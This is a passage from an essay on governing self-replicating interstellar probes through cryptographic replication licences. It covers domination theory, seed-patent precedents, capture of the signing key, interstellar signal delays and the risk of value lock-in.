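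A restriction on copying need not be a form of domination. Pettit calls a power "arbitrary" when it is unchecked, even if its holder uses it well. He cares most about basic liberties, which must be choices that everyone can exercise at once. Copying without limit cannot be one, because the supply of stars is finite and it would eventually amount to taking whatever one likes. Pettit's objection applies to the keyholder's discretion, so a public rule of two copies per star, which the keyholder could neither waive nor tighten, would be more like a traffic law. But his examples of basic liberties include moving home and getting access to material resources, and settlers in space might need new probes for both.

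Critics think Pettit's account condemns too much. In an example from the philosopher Matthew Kramer, a gentle giant could overpower all his neighbours but never would. Parents and nurses could also harm the people in their care. Friedman's remedy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is to count only actual or attempted arbitrary interference as domination. Other critics, including Kramer and Ian Carter, accept that unchecked power reduces freedom, but only because it makes interference more probable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty*, republicans (as Pettit's side call themselves) reply that interference has to be impossible, not just improbable. Any passer-by could stab you, so they specify that interfering with impunity must be impossible. Critics then ask how much punishment is enough, since some stabbings would happen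 even if every attacker went to prison, and the dispute remains open.

The two sides may disagree less than usual about self-replicating probes, because the keyholder has so many chances to use its veto. Suppose a line of probes needs a licence in every generation, and the keyholder refuses one request in a hundred for bad reasons. The chance of getting through 24 generations without a bad refusal is 0.99<sup>24</sup>, or about 79%. A fleet making short hops would need 10,000 generations. Over that many, even a keyholder that wrongly refuses only one request in 10,000 leaves a line a 37% chance of avoiding a bad refusal. So someone who cares only about the probability of interference also has reason to object, unless the keyholder is more reliable than any human institution has been.

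Another critic, Niko Kolodny, might object less. Pettit reports that Kolodny's main complaint is about subordination, which means standing below another person in a social hierarchy. Subordination can arise only between individual people who have a real relationship. Settlers would hardly be subordinate to a licensing committee many light years away whose members they never meet. Kolodny accepts that being subject to an alien power can also be objectionable, but he finds this less clear.

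### Seeds that farmers may not replant

Seeds are the closest real case, because they copy themselves and seed companies have tried to control the copying, first by contract and then by building a lock into the seed.

The US Supreme Court considered the contract in Bowman v. Monsanto (opinion published by WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property). Monsanto had patented a genetic change that lets soybean plants survive the weedkiller glyphosate. Farmers who bought the seed agreed to plant it for only one season and not to save any of the harvest for replanting. Each plant yields dozens of beans with the same trait. At 30 beans per plant, if every bean were replanted, one seed would have 656 billion descendants after eight crops.

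Vernon Bowman, an Indiana farmer, bought the seed on these terms for his first crop each year. For his riskier second crop, he bought soybeans meant for eating from a grain elevator, which buys and resells local harvests. Most of his neighbours grew Monsanto's variety, so he could expect many of the beans to carry the trait. He planted them, sprayed the field, and saved seed from the plants that survived. He harvested eight crops this way before the case reached the courts, which ordered him to pay $84,456.

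Bowman argued that Monsanto's rights had ended with the first sale. A buyer may normally use or resell a patented article, but Justice Elena Kagan wrote that this right has never included making new copies. If it did, a patent on a seed would last for one transaction instead of 20 years. SCOTUSblog's *Bowman v. Monsanto Co* records that the Court unanimously upheld the judgment on 13 May 2013.

The ruling would help an origin less than it helped Monsanto. Bowman also argued that soybeans sprout by themselves, so the bean had made the copies, not him. Kagan called this the "blame-the-bean defense" and pointed out that he had chosen when to plant, what to spray and which seed to save. But she left open cases in which a product copies itself outside the buyer's control, or must copy itself as an incidental step in some other use. A self-replicating probe that multiplies with no one present looks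 more like one of those cases.

A seller can also enforce a contract only after finding out that someone has broken it. A built-in lock would avoid that delay. On 3 March 1998 the US Department of Agriculture and the seed company Delta and Pine Land received a patent on crops that produce sterile seed. According to the USDA, the company treats the seed before sale with a compound that sets off a genetic switch. The farmer's crop grows normally, but as the new seed finishes maturing, an added gene stops it from making a protein it needs to germinate. Untreated seed produces fertile offspring. Unlike a probe that fails closed, the crop therefore reproduces by default, and the company has to act to prevent it.

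The department said the invention would protect companies' sales and stop engineered genes from escaping into wild plants. Critics called it "Terminator". *A bumpy road ahead for genetic biocontainment*, a 2024 paper, says that promoters of such technology presented it mainly as protection for intellectual property, although it also held promise for containment. A replication licence can likewise be used both to contain runaway probes and to keep settlers paying.

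Sterile seed gave its owners no control over farmers, because it never reached the market. *Farmer-suicide in India* reports that India's government banned it in 1998. Monsanto, which planned to merge with Delta and Pine Land, promised in October 1999 not to commercialize it. In *Open Letter From Monsanto CEO Robert B. Shapiro*, Shapiro (1999) cited the concerns of growers and outside experts. He also admitted that the technology was at least five years from market and might not work commercially, so Monsanto gave up less than it seemed to. He left open using a gene that would switch off only the valuable trait and leave the seed fertile. Graham, in *Learning from the "Terminator" debacle*, adds that Monsanto's share price was suffering, but gives most weight to a rebuke from the head of the Rockefeller Foundation.

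In 2000 the member governments of the Convention on Biological Diversity recommended that no member approve field tests of such seeds until scientific data could justify the tests, or sales until strict assessments had shown the seeds to be safe and beneficial. The Convention's *Agricultural Biodiversity* page reproduces the decision, which covers food security and social effects as well as ecology. Because the decision was a recommendation rather than a ban, ETC Group (2000), a campaigning organisation, accused the delegates of abdicating their responsibility. GMWatch's *COP8 keeps de facto moratorium on Terminator* (2006) reports that the members kept the restriction that year.

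Farmers had other protections too. The USDA expected them to still have a choice between varieties with and without the lock, partly because it would not put the lock into the plants it released to the public. In countries where farmers commonly saved seed, they could keep saving traditional varieties. Kagan also observed that Monsanto could not realistically forbid all planting, because no sane farmer would buy seed he could not grow.

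A sole origin would face few of these limits. Its settlers would have no rival supplier, and no assemblers that work without a licence unless they had brought some. No court could overrule it. Its verifying key would stay in the machine until someone replaced it, whereas a patent expires after 20 years. If the origin sold nothing, the settlers' anger could not hurt its sales or share price.

Public resistance is the main limit that could carry over from sterile seed to probes, but probably only before launch. Opponents of sterile seed won while it was still in development, and they lived among the decision-makers. The origin's citizens could similarly refuse to launch probes until the keyholder accepts limits on the conditions it may impose. After launch, the people with the most reason to object will live around other stars, far from the decision-makers.

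The seed dispute also suggests that commercial control can discredit a safety device. *Transgene Bioconfinement*, a 2023 review, still considers sterile seed promising for containing engineered plants such as switchgrass and poplar. It says the original version never reached the market partly because of opposition from growers who could not save seed. *A bumpy road ahead for genetic biocontainment* suggests that the controversy may have put companies off later containment methods. A keyholder that used licences to collect tribute might likewise lead settlers to remove the locks that protect everyone from runaway replication.

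### How a faction could get the key

The keyholder might be a small group from the start. Waller, in *Characterizing Future Authoritarian Governance in the Space Domain*, predicts authoritarian government in the first permanent space settlements. He reasons that they will start as crewed missions with a chain of command, that companies answer to boards rather than voters, and that dissenters will have nowhere else to go. He draws a comparison with the British and Dutch East India Companies, which ruled territory under charters from distant states. Waller is writing about settlements of tens to hundreds of people near Earth, but his points about missions and companies also apply to whoever launches the first probes. Unless the origin made other arrangements, a space agency or a company would hold the signing key at first.

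A publicly held signing key can still come under private control. The key is only a number, so a thief can copy it and the owner may not notice. A party that takes over the licensing office, by an election or a coup, also gets the key. Over thousands of years, the public might lose interest and leave the job to a guild of specialists who choose their own successors. The probes would accept signatures from any of these groups, because a valid signature proves only that the signer has the key, not that they have a right to it. A general who seizes a capital still has to persuade soldiers to follow orders, but the locks on the probes will open for anyone with the key.

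Even a brief capture of the signing key could have lasting effects. The Galaxy-wide fleet in the earlier calculation needs about 141 billion licences. A computer centre making a million signatures per second could sign them all in about 39 hours, so a faction that held the key for a weekend could license the whole expansion. It could also license a new blueprint in which the checking device has a different verifying key, matched to a signing key only the faction has. Probes built to that blueprint, and their descendants, would reject licences signed with the old key. If the rightful keyholder then recovered the old key, it would control only the probes that still had the old device.

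MacAskill calls the general pattern "lock-in escape velocity". A government that is secure for 10 years can use that time to make itself secure for another 20, and then use those 20 to secure 40 more. The new verifying key would give a faction the same result in one step, at least where its licences arrived first.

### Who would hold sole power, and what would they do with it?

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill gives three reasons to expect concentrated power to turn out badly. His subject is a single dictator over the whole world, but the reasons apply fairly well to a keyholder. People who seek and win such power are more likely than average to be sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic. They are also less likely to improve their values, because moral progress often depends on open debate, and a dictator never has to hear an opposing argument. A world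 with one ruler also loses the gains from trade between moral views. If one group mainly wants a few stars left wild and another wants as many inhabited worlds as possible, they can divide the Galaxy so that both get nearly everything they want, but a ruler who holds only one of those views has no reason to make the bargain.

MacAskill concedes that a dictatorship does not settle the future by itself, because the dictator might reflect at length or later give up power. This reply is stronger if the alternative is Hanson's race for resources, in which colonists who stopped to reflect would lose the frontier. A single keyholder could give everyone time to think, which competitors could not do for themselves. The claim about character applies to people who seize power, but a civilization could appoint a keyholder who doesn't want the job.

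Whoever chooses the keyholders would have to keep choosing well for a very long time. If each keyholder serves 50 years, an expansion lasting 10 million years needs 200,000 of them. Suppose one in a thousand would use the key to entrench themselves permanently, and one in a hundred would give the power up for good by signing everything in advance, which would also end the keyholder's protection against runaway replication. Both acts are irreversible, so the outcome depends on which kind of keyholder comes first. With those odds, it would be one who gives up the power about 91% of the time. If the two kinds were equally common, it would be 50%. MacAskill's point about character suggests that the real odds are worse than the population average, because people who would entrench themselves have a strong reason to compete for the post, and people who would give up the power have much less.

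## How much control survives the distance between stars?

In *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, an essay on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson expects future rulers to try to stop their civilization from spreading. He thinks that much stronger world government is likely over the coming centuries, and that it would manage economic competition, overpopulation and changing values. Independent colonies could undo its work locally and would lower its rulers' status, so rulers would want to ban colonies or control them tightly. But distance makes it hard to require central approval for faraway decisions, and including colonists in government as equals would slow everything down. Because a single colony that escapes and keeps expanding can cancel out every success elsewhere, Hanson thinks rulers may be strongly tempted to ban colonies beyond some manageable limit.

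A replication licence might let rulers permit colonies and still require approval.

### A veto without a garrison

The older idea for controlling distant settlements is to station military forces nearby. *Xenology*, a book on extraterrestrial civilizations, describes a hypothetical galactic government that keeps outposts and supply depots near populated systems and dispatches warships by remote control. One reader of Hanson's essay doubted that this would work even 25 light years away, because a governor and garrison there would wait generations for replacements or supplies and would have little reason to obey.

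The keyholder can enforce a licence without stationing a force near the probe. If the keyholder doesn't respond to a request, the lock inside the probe prevents it from replicating. Refusal is therefore no harder at 50,000 light years than at 12. This answers the part of Hanson's worry that concerns enforcement, at least for machines that still have working locks. But an approval still has to travel from the keyholder to the probe.

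### The cost of asking home

Signal delay complicates control even within the solar system. A signal to Mars takes roughly 4 to 24 minutes one way, and The Space Review writes that at such distances "Command becomes anticipation." An interstellar fleet would face a much longer delay at every stop if it used licences on report, which the keyholder signs only after a probe reports from the copying site.

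No published source calculates the effect on an expansion, but the calculation is short. Suppose each probe flies a distance *L* at speed *v*, reports home when it arrives, waits for the licence and then spends a time *b* building its offspring. It never sends a request ahead of its arrival. At a distance *r* from the origin, the report and the reply each take *r/c*, where *c* is the speed of light, so each hop takes

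2r/c + b + L/v

The frontier advances by *L* in that time. Adding up the hops from home out to distance *r* gives the total time *t*:

r<sup>2</sup>/c + (b + L/v)r = Lt

Because of the *r*<sup>2</sup> term, doubling the distance eventually quadruples the time.

The table uses hops of 10 light years, 100 years of building, and a speed of 0.1*c*, which is ten times Barlow's figure. Nicholson and Forgan (2013), in *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales*, explain that earlier modellers chose 0.1*c* because it is slow enough for them to ignore relativity but keeps trips between stars reasonably short.

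| Distance from the origin | Wait for each licence | Time to get there with licences on report | Time without the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 light years | 200 years | 3,000 years | 2,000 years |
| 1,000 light years | 2,000 years | 120,000 years | 20,000 years |
| 10,000 light years | 20,000 years | 10.2 million years | 200,000 years |
| 50,000 light years | 100,000 years | 251 million years | 1 million years |

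Beyond 100 light years, the wait takes longer than the flight and the building combined. At 50,000 light years, the frontier advances at about 30 kilometres per second. Faster probes would hardly help, because the expansion would still take 250 million years even if they flew at almost the speed of light and built their offspring instantly. Nicholson and Forgan give 1 million to 100 million years as the usual estimate for colonising the Galaxy.

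At 50 years per term, an expansion that slow would need about 5 million keyholders.

The origin could cut the total time by about half a million years by having probes build their offspring while they wait and unlock them when the licence arrives. Hops of 100 light years would cut it to about 26 million years but leave the stars in between for later. Letting each licence cover ten generations would also cut it to about 26 million years, but a single report could then lead to 59,049 probes.

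Scouts could remove the wait entirely. Suppose the origin sends simple probes, which cannot copy themselves, straight to every star at 0.1*c*. A scout reaches a star 50,000 light years away in year 500,000, and a licence based on its report arrives by year 600,000. The copying fleet, which stops to build along the way, arrives in year 1 million. But the origin has to build a scout for every star, which gives up the main attraction of self-replicating probes. On MacAskill's energy estimate, an origin with enough resources could still launch them all.

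### Speed or informed control

Scouts cannot give the keyholder up-to-date information. Any licence based on a report from a destination uses information that is at least 2*r/c* old, the round-trip light time, when the probe there acts on it. At 50,000 light years, that is 100,000 years. If a probe had surveyed the Earth 100,000 years ago, it would have reported small groups of people with stone tools, and the keyholder's reply would be arriving about now. A report that old is still good enough for counting a system's asteroids, but it is a poor guide to who lives there.

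Advance licences bring the expansion time back down to 1 million years without scouts. But the keyholder signs them without knowing whether a system has life, whether another civilization has claimed it, or whether the probes that reach it still work properly.

Engineers who design spacecraft networks face a similar choice. On Earth, a computer can check with a trusted authority that a key is still valid just before using it. Burleigh, Horres and colleagues (2018) explain in *Architecture for Delay-Tolerant Key Administration* that such checks are not feasible over long delays. Their design instead sends out verified keys in bulletins before anyone needs them, and distributes cancellations the same way.

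A keyholder could also sign licences in advance and cancel them if something went wrong. Suppose a line of probes starts causing trouble 10,000 light years from home while expanding outward at 0.05*c*, the average speed without waits. The news takes 10,000 years to reach the keyholder, and the cancellation catches the front of the line about 11,050 light years from home, after about 105 more generations. Cancelling a licence is also weaker than withholding one, which keeps the probe locked. A probe can keep replicating if it never receives the cancellation, so settlers could defeat the cancellation by switching off the receiver.

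An origin could issue licences on report near home and in advance farther out. In the example above, requiring reports out to a distance *R* adds *R*<sup>2</sup>/(*cL*) to the million years. For the nearest 1,000 light years, the added delay is 100,000 years, which seems modest, but that region is only 1/2,500 of the area of a disc 50,000 light years in radius. Covering a quarter of the disc would add 62.5 million years.

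Reiss and Feng (2025), in *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox*, describe how a civilization could experience shorter delays by living on ships that travel close to the speed of light, where time passes more slowly. They calculate that a civilization using roughly the full power of a star could slow its time by a factor of 10,000. A keyholder on board would experience a 100,000-year exchange as ten years and the 251-million-year expansion as about 25,000, making it easier to remain the same institution. But settlers around ordinary stars would still wait the full 100,000 years, and from the keyholder's point of view, every emergency would unfold 10,000 times faster. Reiss and Feng also warn that such ships are vulnerable to destruction and that hostile civilizations could arise within a relatively short time.

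### Between galaxies

Beyond our own group of galaxies, some requests would never get an answer, because the expansion of the universe eventually carries distant galaxies out of reach. Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, treats the distance that light leaving today can ever cover, about 16.6 billion light years, as a budget. Distances here are measured on a map that expands with the universe. With *v* as a fraction of the speed of light, flying to a colony at distance *R* uses up *R/v* of the budget. A report and its answer use another 2*R*. The share of the civilization's final volume from which a new colony can report home and hear back is therefore

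1 / (1 + 2v)<sup>3</sup>

At half the speed of light, this is one-eighth. Close to the speed of light, it is 1/27.

These shares assume that the fleet never waits for permission. If it had to ask home before every hop of 10 million light years, the same budget would become

r<sup>2</sup>/L + r/v = 16.6 billion light years

ignoring building time. At half the speed of light, the expansion would end about 400 million light years from home, instead of 8.3 billion. It would cover about one ten-thousandth of the volume. An origin that wanted to settle other galaxies would have to give up licences on report for nearly all of them. Gravity holds our own group of galaxies together, so Olson's limit does not apply within it.

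### Controls that last and controls that fade

A keyholder's most durable controls are those that need no new information. It can still decide whether locked machines copy themselves and which design they copy, because every probe carries the lock and the verifying key. *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* argues that a system of galactic government must spread ahead of settlers, or at least with them. A licensing rule meets that requirement because it travels with the probes, although the keyholder still makes its decisions at the origin.

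Forgan (2011), in *Spatio-temporal Constraints on the Zoo Hypothesis, and the Breakdown of Total Hegemony*, argues that the finite speed of light keeps an early civilization from immediately influencing a later one that is far enough away. If civilizations arise at unrelated times and places, none can dominate the whole Galaxy. A licensing rule avoids this delay only among the origin's own probes, because they had the rule before they left.

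Control over the design could matter a great deal. *Governments Might Prefer Bringing Resources Back to the Solar System*, a forum post written for Arb Research, argues that no government in the solar system could rule settlements beyond the nearest few stars, so it might prefer machines that harvest other systems and ship the resources home. This would work only if the machines could not found a self-sufficient settlement or could be trusted not to. A keyholder could try to meet that condition by signing only blueprints for harvesters. Shipping would waste some of the resources, as the post acknowledges, but the government would keep direct control of the rest.

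The keyholder can also assign stars in advance. To keep their simulated probes from visiting the same star twice, Nicholson and Forgan gave every probe instant knowledge of all the others' movements, which they admit is unrealistic. Assignments made before launch would prevent repeat visits without any communication. If a probe broke down on the way, though, its star would stay empty until the keyholder found out and reassigned it.

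Supervision fades much faster. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 requires governments to give private space missions "authorization and continuing supervision". Haqq-Misra (2023) notes in *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty* that the treaty also provides for inspection visits, which may be infeasible between stars, and that communication delays may make some local autonomy inevitable. A licence authorizes each new copy, but a keyholder that learns of events 50,000 years late can hardly supervise the probes.

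The same delay affects punishment. Nautilus compares this to calling the police about a robbery and having them arrive three weeks later. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) concludes that any system relying on watching and punishing across millions of light years will fail, and proposes putting the enforcer on the probe instead. Within the Galaxy, a keyholder can still punish a settlement by refusing its next licence, but at 50,000 light years the refusal takes effect 100,000 years after the offence. If settlers halve the weight they give a penalty for every 10,000 years of delay, they will give this one about a thousandth of its full weight.

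Bargains also become harder to enforce. Forethought imagines Earl on Earth and Andy in the Andromeda galaxy, who each agree to spend resources on something the other values. If Andy cheats, Earl keeps spending resources on his side of the deal for about 2 million years before he finds out. A keyholder is better placed than Earl because it can refuse to sign until the settlement has done its part, but it may have to rely on the settlement's own reports as evidence.

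### What settlers could do while they wait

While settlers wait for a licence, their existing factory can stockpile fuel and parts that don't count as copies, so they can launch soon after the licence arrives. They could also change their minds. At 1,000 light years, the reply comes 2,000 years after the request, and by then the government that applied may no longer exist.

Skilled settlers could also bypass the lock by building their own seed factory. On the earlier estimate, this would take 540 years, or 5,400 if the factory grew more slowly. More than 270 light years from home, the wait for a licence is longer than 540 years, and more than 2,700 light years away, it is longer than 5,400. Past those distances, settlers who started building when they sent their request would finish before the reply arrived.

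Neighbouring settlements can also talk to one another much faster than they can talk to the keyholder. Two settlements 10 light years apart can send a message and get a reply in 20 years. If they are 50,000 light years from the keyholder, they can complete 5,000 such exchanges in the time it takes to get one answer from home. They could agree on their own rules for expansion and share a design without the lock, and the keyholder would hear nothing about it for 50,000 years.

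## Could licences fix early values for good?

A keyholder 50,000 light years away can hardly govern settlers, but the settlers' machines still carry its lock, and the "Design" field of each licence still sets the goals a new machine starts with. The values the origin held around launch day might therefore shape the Galaxy long after the origin has lost contact with it. People who study the long-term future call this kind of permanence lock-in.

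### What counts as lock-in

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) defines lock-in by what a very well-informed observer could predict. A feature of the long-run future becomes locked in at some moment if its outcome was notably uncertain before, and far fewer outcomes remain likely afterwards. Value lock-in occurs when powerful actors, who could previously have ended up with any of many different values, all hold values from a much smaller set and none is likely to adopt a value from outside it. The paper also counts lock-in that lasts for millions of years rather than forever, provided it makes a substantial difference to how good the future is.

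The philosopher Toby Ord had earlier used "lock-in" for a state in which key aspects of a civilization's future "are almost impossible to change". Finnveden and colleagues avoid this definition because it depends on whose powers one considers.

With a replication licence, the two definitions can give different answers. The keyholder can sign a new design at any time, so on Ord's definition the fleet is locked in for the settlers but not for the keyholder. The other definition depends on how likely the keyholder is to use that freedom. Suppose ten factions with different values have equal chances of winning the signing key, and the winner has a 1% chance of ever changing its mind. Before the contest, each set of values has a 10% chance of guiding the fleet. Afterwards, the winner's values have a 99% chance. If control over copying leaves the keyholder and its allies as the only powerful actors,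 this is value lock-in, even though a single signature could undo it. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill treats cases where the people in power could change things but won't as central to the idea.

Lock-in in this sense isn't always bad. Finnveden and colleagues admit that their definition covers both a rash decision and the settled view of a society that has thought for a very long time and would still listen to a new argument.

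### From a signature to a lasting goal

Nobody seems to have published an account of how replication licences could make values permanent, but the argument is short. Suppose the origin wants its probes never to disturb living things, including microbes. Its engineers write this goal into the blueprint, and the keyholder signs only licences that forbid changes to the design. After the probes have spread to a thousand stars, one of them concludes that microbes don't matter. It can act on that conclusion itself, but it has inherited the same verifying key as every other probe, so it cannot build offspring that lack the rule unless the keyholder agrees.

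The record of the original goal can also survive for a very long time. The simplest error correction method is to keep several copies of a file and use the majority value for each bit. If each bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping between repairs, the majority of three copies will be wrong about three times in a trillion. With seven copies, the chance falls to about 3.5 × 10<sup>−23</sup>. This works only if the errors are independent, and a meteor that hits a computer damages every copy inside it. Finnveden and colleagues therefore recommend keeping copies in many places, which a fleet of probes does anyway.

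A perfect record of a goal does not guarantee that a machine will keep pursuing it. Finnveden and colleagues point out that a capable machine has to learn about the world, and if its goals are as hard to separate from its other thinking as people's seem to be, learning could occasionally shift them. The meaning of a word in the goal could also change, for example if the probe discovered something that is only arguably a microbe. An institution that feared such drift could regularly restore its machines to a tested earlier state, or start fresh copies of the original to judge hard cases.

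A licence that fixes the design similarly resets the goals every time a probe copies itself. Each copy starts from the licensed design, so drift does not build up across generations. If a probe's goals have a 1 in 100,000 chance of drifting each year, about 1.5% of probes will have drifted by the end of a 1,500-year generation. A single probe that ran for 10 million years without a reset would almost certainly drift.

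Assuming artificial general intelligence (AGI), Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that a society could maintain this kind of stability for a trillion years, barring interference from aliens. By AGI they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person. Distance would not prevent this stability, because each expedition could carry the same stable values and an agreed procedure for settling any differences if two branches met again.

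Hanson is more doubtful. In Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he observes that firms, cities and nations are roughly immortal, yet their values often change a great deal, and that software is also immortal but rots. The software comparison is weaker for a licensed blueprint, because software changes largely when people rewrite it, and the lock rejects any rewritten blueprint. But the keyholder is itself an organization, and the licence doesn't stop it from changing as other organizations do.

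### The design, the decider and the decider's values

A licensing scheme might fix a design, a rule about who decides, or the values of whoever decides. These are easy to confuse because any of the three could lead a fleet to copy one blueprint for a million years, and the fleet would look the same from outside in each case.

The design is the easiest to revise. If the keyholder comes to think that microbes don't matter, it signs a new fingerprint, and later probes leave without the rule.

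The verifying key determines who decides. Settlers cannot remove it by vote, and only the current keyholder can license probes that carry a different key.

The licence doesn't contain the keyholder's values. An elected committee with the key could reverse its policy on microbes after every election, and the probes would accept each reversal. Such a fleet would be stable in the face of everything except "those people's decisions", a phrase Finnveden and colleagues use about institutions in general. They think this arrangement might be good if the few permitted sources of change are ones that people endorse, such as democratic voting or moral reflection.

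Licences would probably not produce value lock-in if keyholders were replaced at an ordinary rate. If each keyholder serves 50 years, as before, and one in a hundred brings in values that none of its predecessors held, new values would arrive every 5,000 years on average, or about 2,000 times during a 10-million-year expansion. Regions of the Galaxy settled at different times would therefore be built according to different values.

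### How the arrangement could harden

Turnover stops if the keyholder never ages. MacAskill gives the example of Stalin, who could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself if he had uploaded his mind in the 1950s or trained an AI to imitate him closely. A keyholder would need only enough copies to staff the office that signs licences.

It isn't clear how much difference ageing makes. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan's view that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. They also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that without ageing the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer. Both could be true, since most dictators presumably lose power before they would die of old age. Immortality would then make the most difference for a keyholder that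 was already safe from rivals.

Another way to stop change is to sign a final batch of licences and destroy the signing key. If those licences leave the design open, the origin gives up its control. If they fix the design, every licensed copy will follow the launch-day blueprint and nobody, including the origin, can revise it, which is also lock-in on Ord's definition. An origin might destroy the key with good intentions, so that no thief or tyrant could ever use it.

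The design would matter even more if probes also built the settlers. MacAskill expects most future beings to be AIs whose makers choose their preferences, and thinks parents may eventually choose their biological children's preferences too. He recalls the physicist Max Planck's view that science advances when older generations die and newer ones with better ideas replace them. If moral progress works the same way, it needs new minds that haven't been taught too much about what to believe. A blueprint that specified the settlers' values would not produce such minds. If the settlers are instead people who travelled or grew up freely, the licence applies only to their machines.

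A keyholder could also lock in values gradually. MacAskill's lock-in escape velocity, in which each period of secure power makes a longer one possible, applies to rules as well as to the people in power. A world might begin with a few minimal moral norms that lead over time to much more thorough lock-in. A licensing office could begin by checking blueprints only for copying errors, which requires a list of approved fingerprints. With no new machinery, it could then use the list to refuse blueprints with dangerous goals, and later those with merely unfashionable ones. Finnveden and colleagues note that in such a process, there may be no clear moment when lock-in happens.

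### How long could it last?

Small risks add up over such long periods. If the arrangement has the same chance *k* of ending each year, then

chance of lasting t years = (1 − k)<sup>t</sup>

expected duration = 1/k years

The yearly chance *k* has to cover everything that could end the arrangement, including theft of the key, a broken signature method, a successful revolt and a change of mind. If four causes each had a one in 4 million chance a year, *k* would be about one in a million, and the arrangement would last about a million years on average. It would have only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting through a 10-million-year expansion. For an even chance of lasting that long, *k* would have to be about one in 14 million.

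Nobody knows *k*, and that uncertainty raises the expected duration. Suppose there is a 90% chance that *k* is one in a million and a 10% chance that it is one in a billion. The expected duration is then about 100 million years, nearly all of it from the less likely case. Someone can therefore accept that lock-in would probably end within a few million years and still think most of the danger lies in the chance that it would last longer.

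The formula also assumes a constant *k*, but lock-in escape velocity requires *k* to fall. Suppose a keyholder faces a 10% chance of losing control in each of a series of periods, which last 10 years, then 20, then 40, and so on. Twenty periods cover about 10.5 million years, and the chance of keeping control through all of them is 12%. That is far better than a constant *k* of one in a million would give, but the chance still shrinks towards zero as more periods pass. If the risk also halves with every period, to 5%, then 2.5% and so on, the keyholder has about an 81% chance of keeping control forever. Escape velocity therefore requires the risk per period to fall quickly, as well as the periods to get longer.

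Other civilizations may limit how long a lock-in could last. Hanson expects any power that dominated Earth's civilization to face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years. Finnveden and colleagues agree that the first sight of another civilization is probably billions of years away, so it would do little to shorten a lock-in lasting millions of years.

A temporary lock-in can also have permanent effects. In the earlier example without waits, probes crossed 50,000 light years in a million years. A licensing rule with an expected duration of a million years would have a 37% chance of lasting until the probes finished, and by then the designs it allowed would be in most of the Galaxy's star systems.

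### Expansion without licences is a lock-in too

Dropping the licences would not prevent lock-in. As one example of lock-in, Finnveden and colleagues describe independent groups sending waves of settlement in different directions, after which coordinating everyone may be permanently impossible.

The first division of the stars could also become permanent. If one group leaves a star a century before another, and both follow the same routes at an average of one-twentieth of the speed of light, the first will be 5 light years ahead everywhere, about the distance between neighbouring stars. If space is defence-dominant, the group that left first will own the Galaxy. MacAskill calls this sort of rule "seizers keepers" in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025). He thinks it is reasonably likely to happen by default and very unlikely to be the best approach.

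Past defensive advantages, such as those of castles and trenches, were temporary. MacAskill argues that they might last in space if technology eventually reaches a point where no major inventions remain to overturn them.

This locks in a distribution of power, and perhaps the absence of any common authority, but not yet values. Thousands of independent settlements could keep changing their values in different directions. The reply therefore needs a further reason to expect the range of values to narrow, and competition might be one.

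Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, describes an "evolutionary future", in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His example is farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people per acre, so farmers tended to win the fights over land. Over thousands of years nearly everyone became a farmer or a farmer's subject, though humanity never chose this. Assadi expects that in space, agents who want resources for anything besides making more of themselves might gradually lose out to agents who don't, much as they do on Hanson's frontier. Competition can also change what people value, so even if someone later stops the competition, the survivors will choose a future by the values it left them with.

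Assadi thinks that a world government, strong coordination among many parties or a strong defensive advantage could each prevent this. If an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of them, its probability is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither)

He supplies no figures, but multiplying invented ones of 50%, 60% and 50% gives 15%. Dismissing the danger requires being very confident that at least one of the three protections will exist.

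A replication licence resembles a world government whose only power is to refuse copies. It might supply the missing protection for the origin's own fleet. Assadi counts defensive advantage as a protection against competition, while MacAskill counts it as a cause of lock-in. The two views are compatible because defensive advantage lets settlers ignore their rivals once they hold a system, which makes the race to get there more important. Assadi mentions the hope that groups with gentler values could compete hard at first and turn to what they care about once they were safe. This requires them to remember what they cared about and to be willing to give up present consumption for benefits in the far future.

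The solution might also do more harm than the problem. Assadi warns that moving towards a world government increases the risk of global tyranny, and he quotes Caplan's argument that a regime with no outside rivals could safely follow the rule "Avoid all change". A keyholder could follow that rule by never signing a new fingerprint, which is also the policy that takes the least work.

Hanson raises a similar objection against MacAskill. He says values could become fixed either because a single power takes over and imposes its own, or because competition in a stable universe gradually favours the fittest values. He guesses that values would converge much faster under central bodies strong enough to limit competition than under competition itself. MacAskill had acknowledged part of this difficulty in *What We Owe the Future*, where he calls it the "lock-in paradox". A society may need to lock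 in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. Hanson thinks MacAskill underestimates how dangerous such institutions would be.

Neither route is clearly more likely to lead to good values. Suppose that any group's early values have a 30% chance of being badly mistaken. With one keyholder, there is a 30% chance that the mistake covers the whole Galaxy. With 100 independent groups that each take an equal share, between 15% and 45% of the Galaxy will almost certainly end up with badly mistaken values. The average is 30% in both cases, but the licence changes the spread. The choice therefore depends on whether the keyholder is wiser than a typical group, and on whether a 30% chance of bad values everywhere is worse than near-certainty of bad values in about a third of the Galaxy. Timing also matters, because an origin can start out strict and sign open licences later, but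 if it starts out permissive it cannot call the settlers back.

### The case for fixing a few rules

One compromise is to fix very little. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that some things, such as basic human rights, might be worth securing for a very long time, and that some stability may be needed to stop bad values from ever being locked in. Many groups would also agree that certain catastrophes must not happen even once.

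The number of stars strengthens this argument. If each of 100 billion settled systems had a one-in-ten-million chance of becoming a place of mass torture, about 10,000 would become one. Defence dominance might prevent their neighbours from intervening in any of them.

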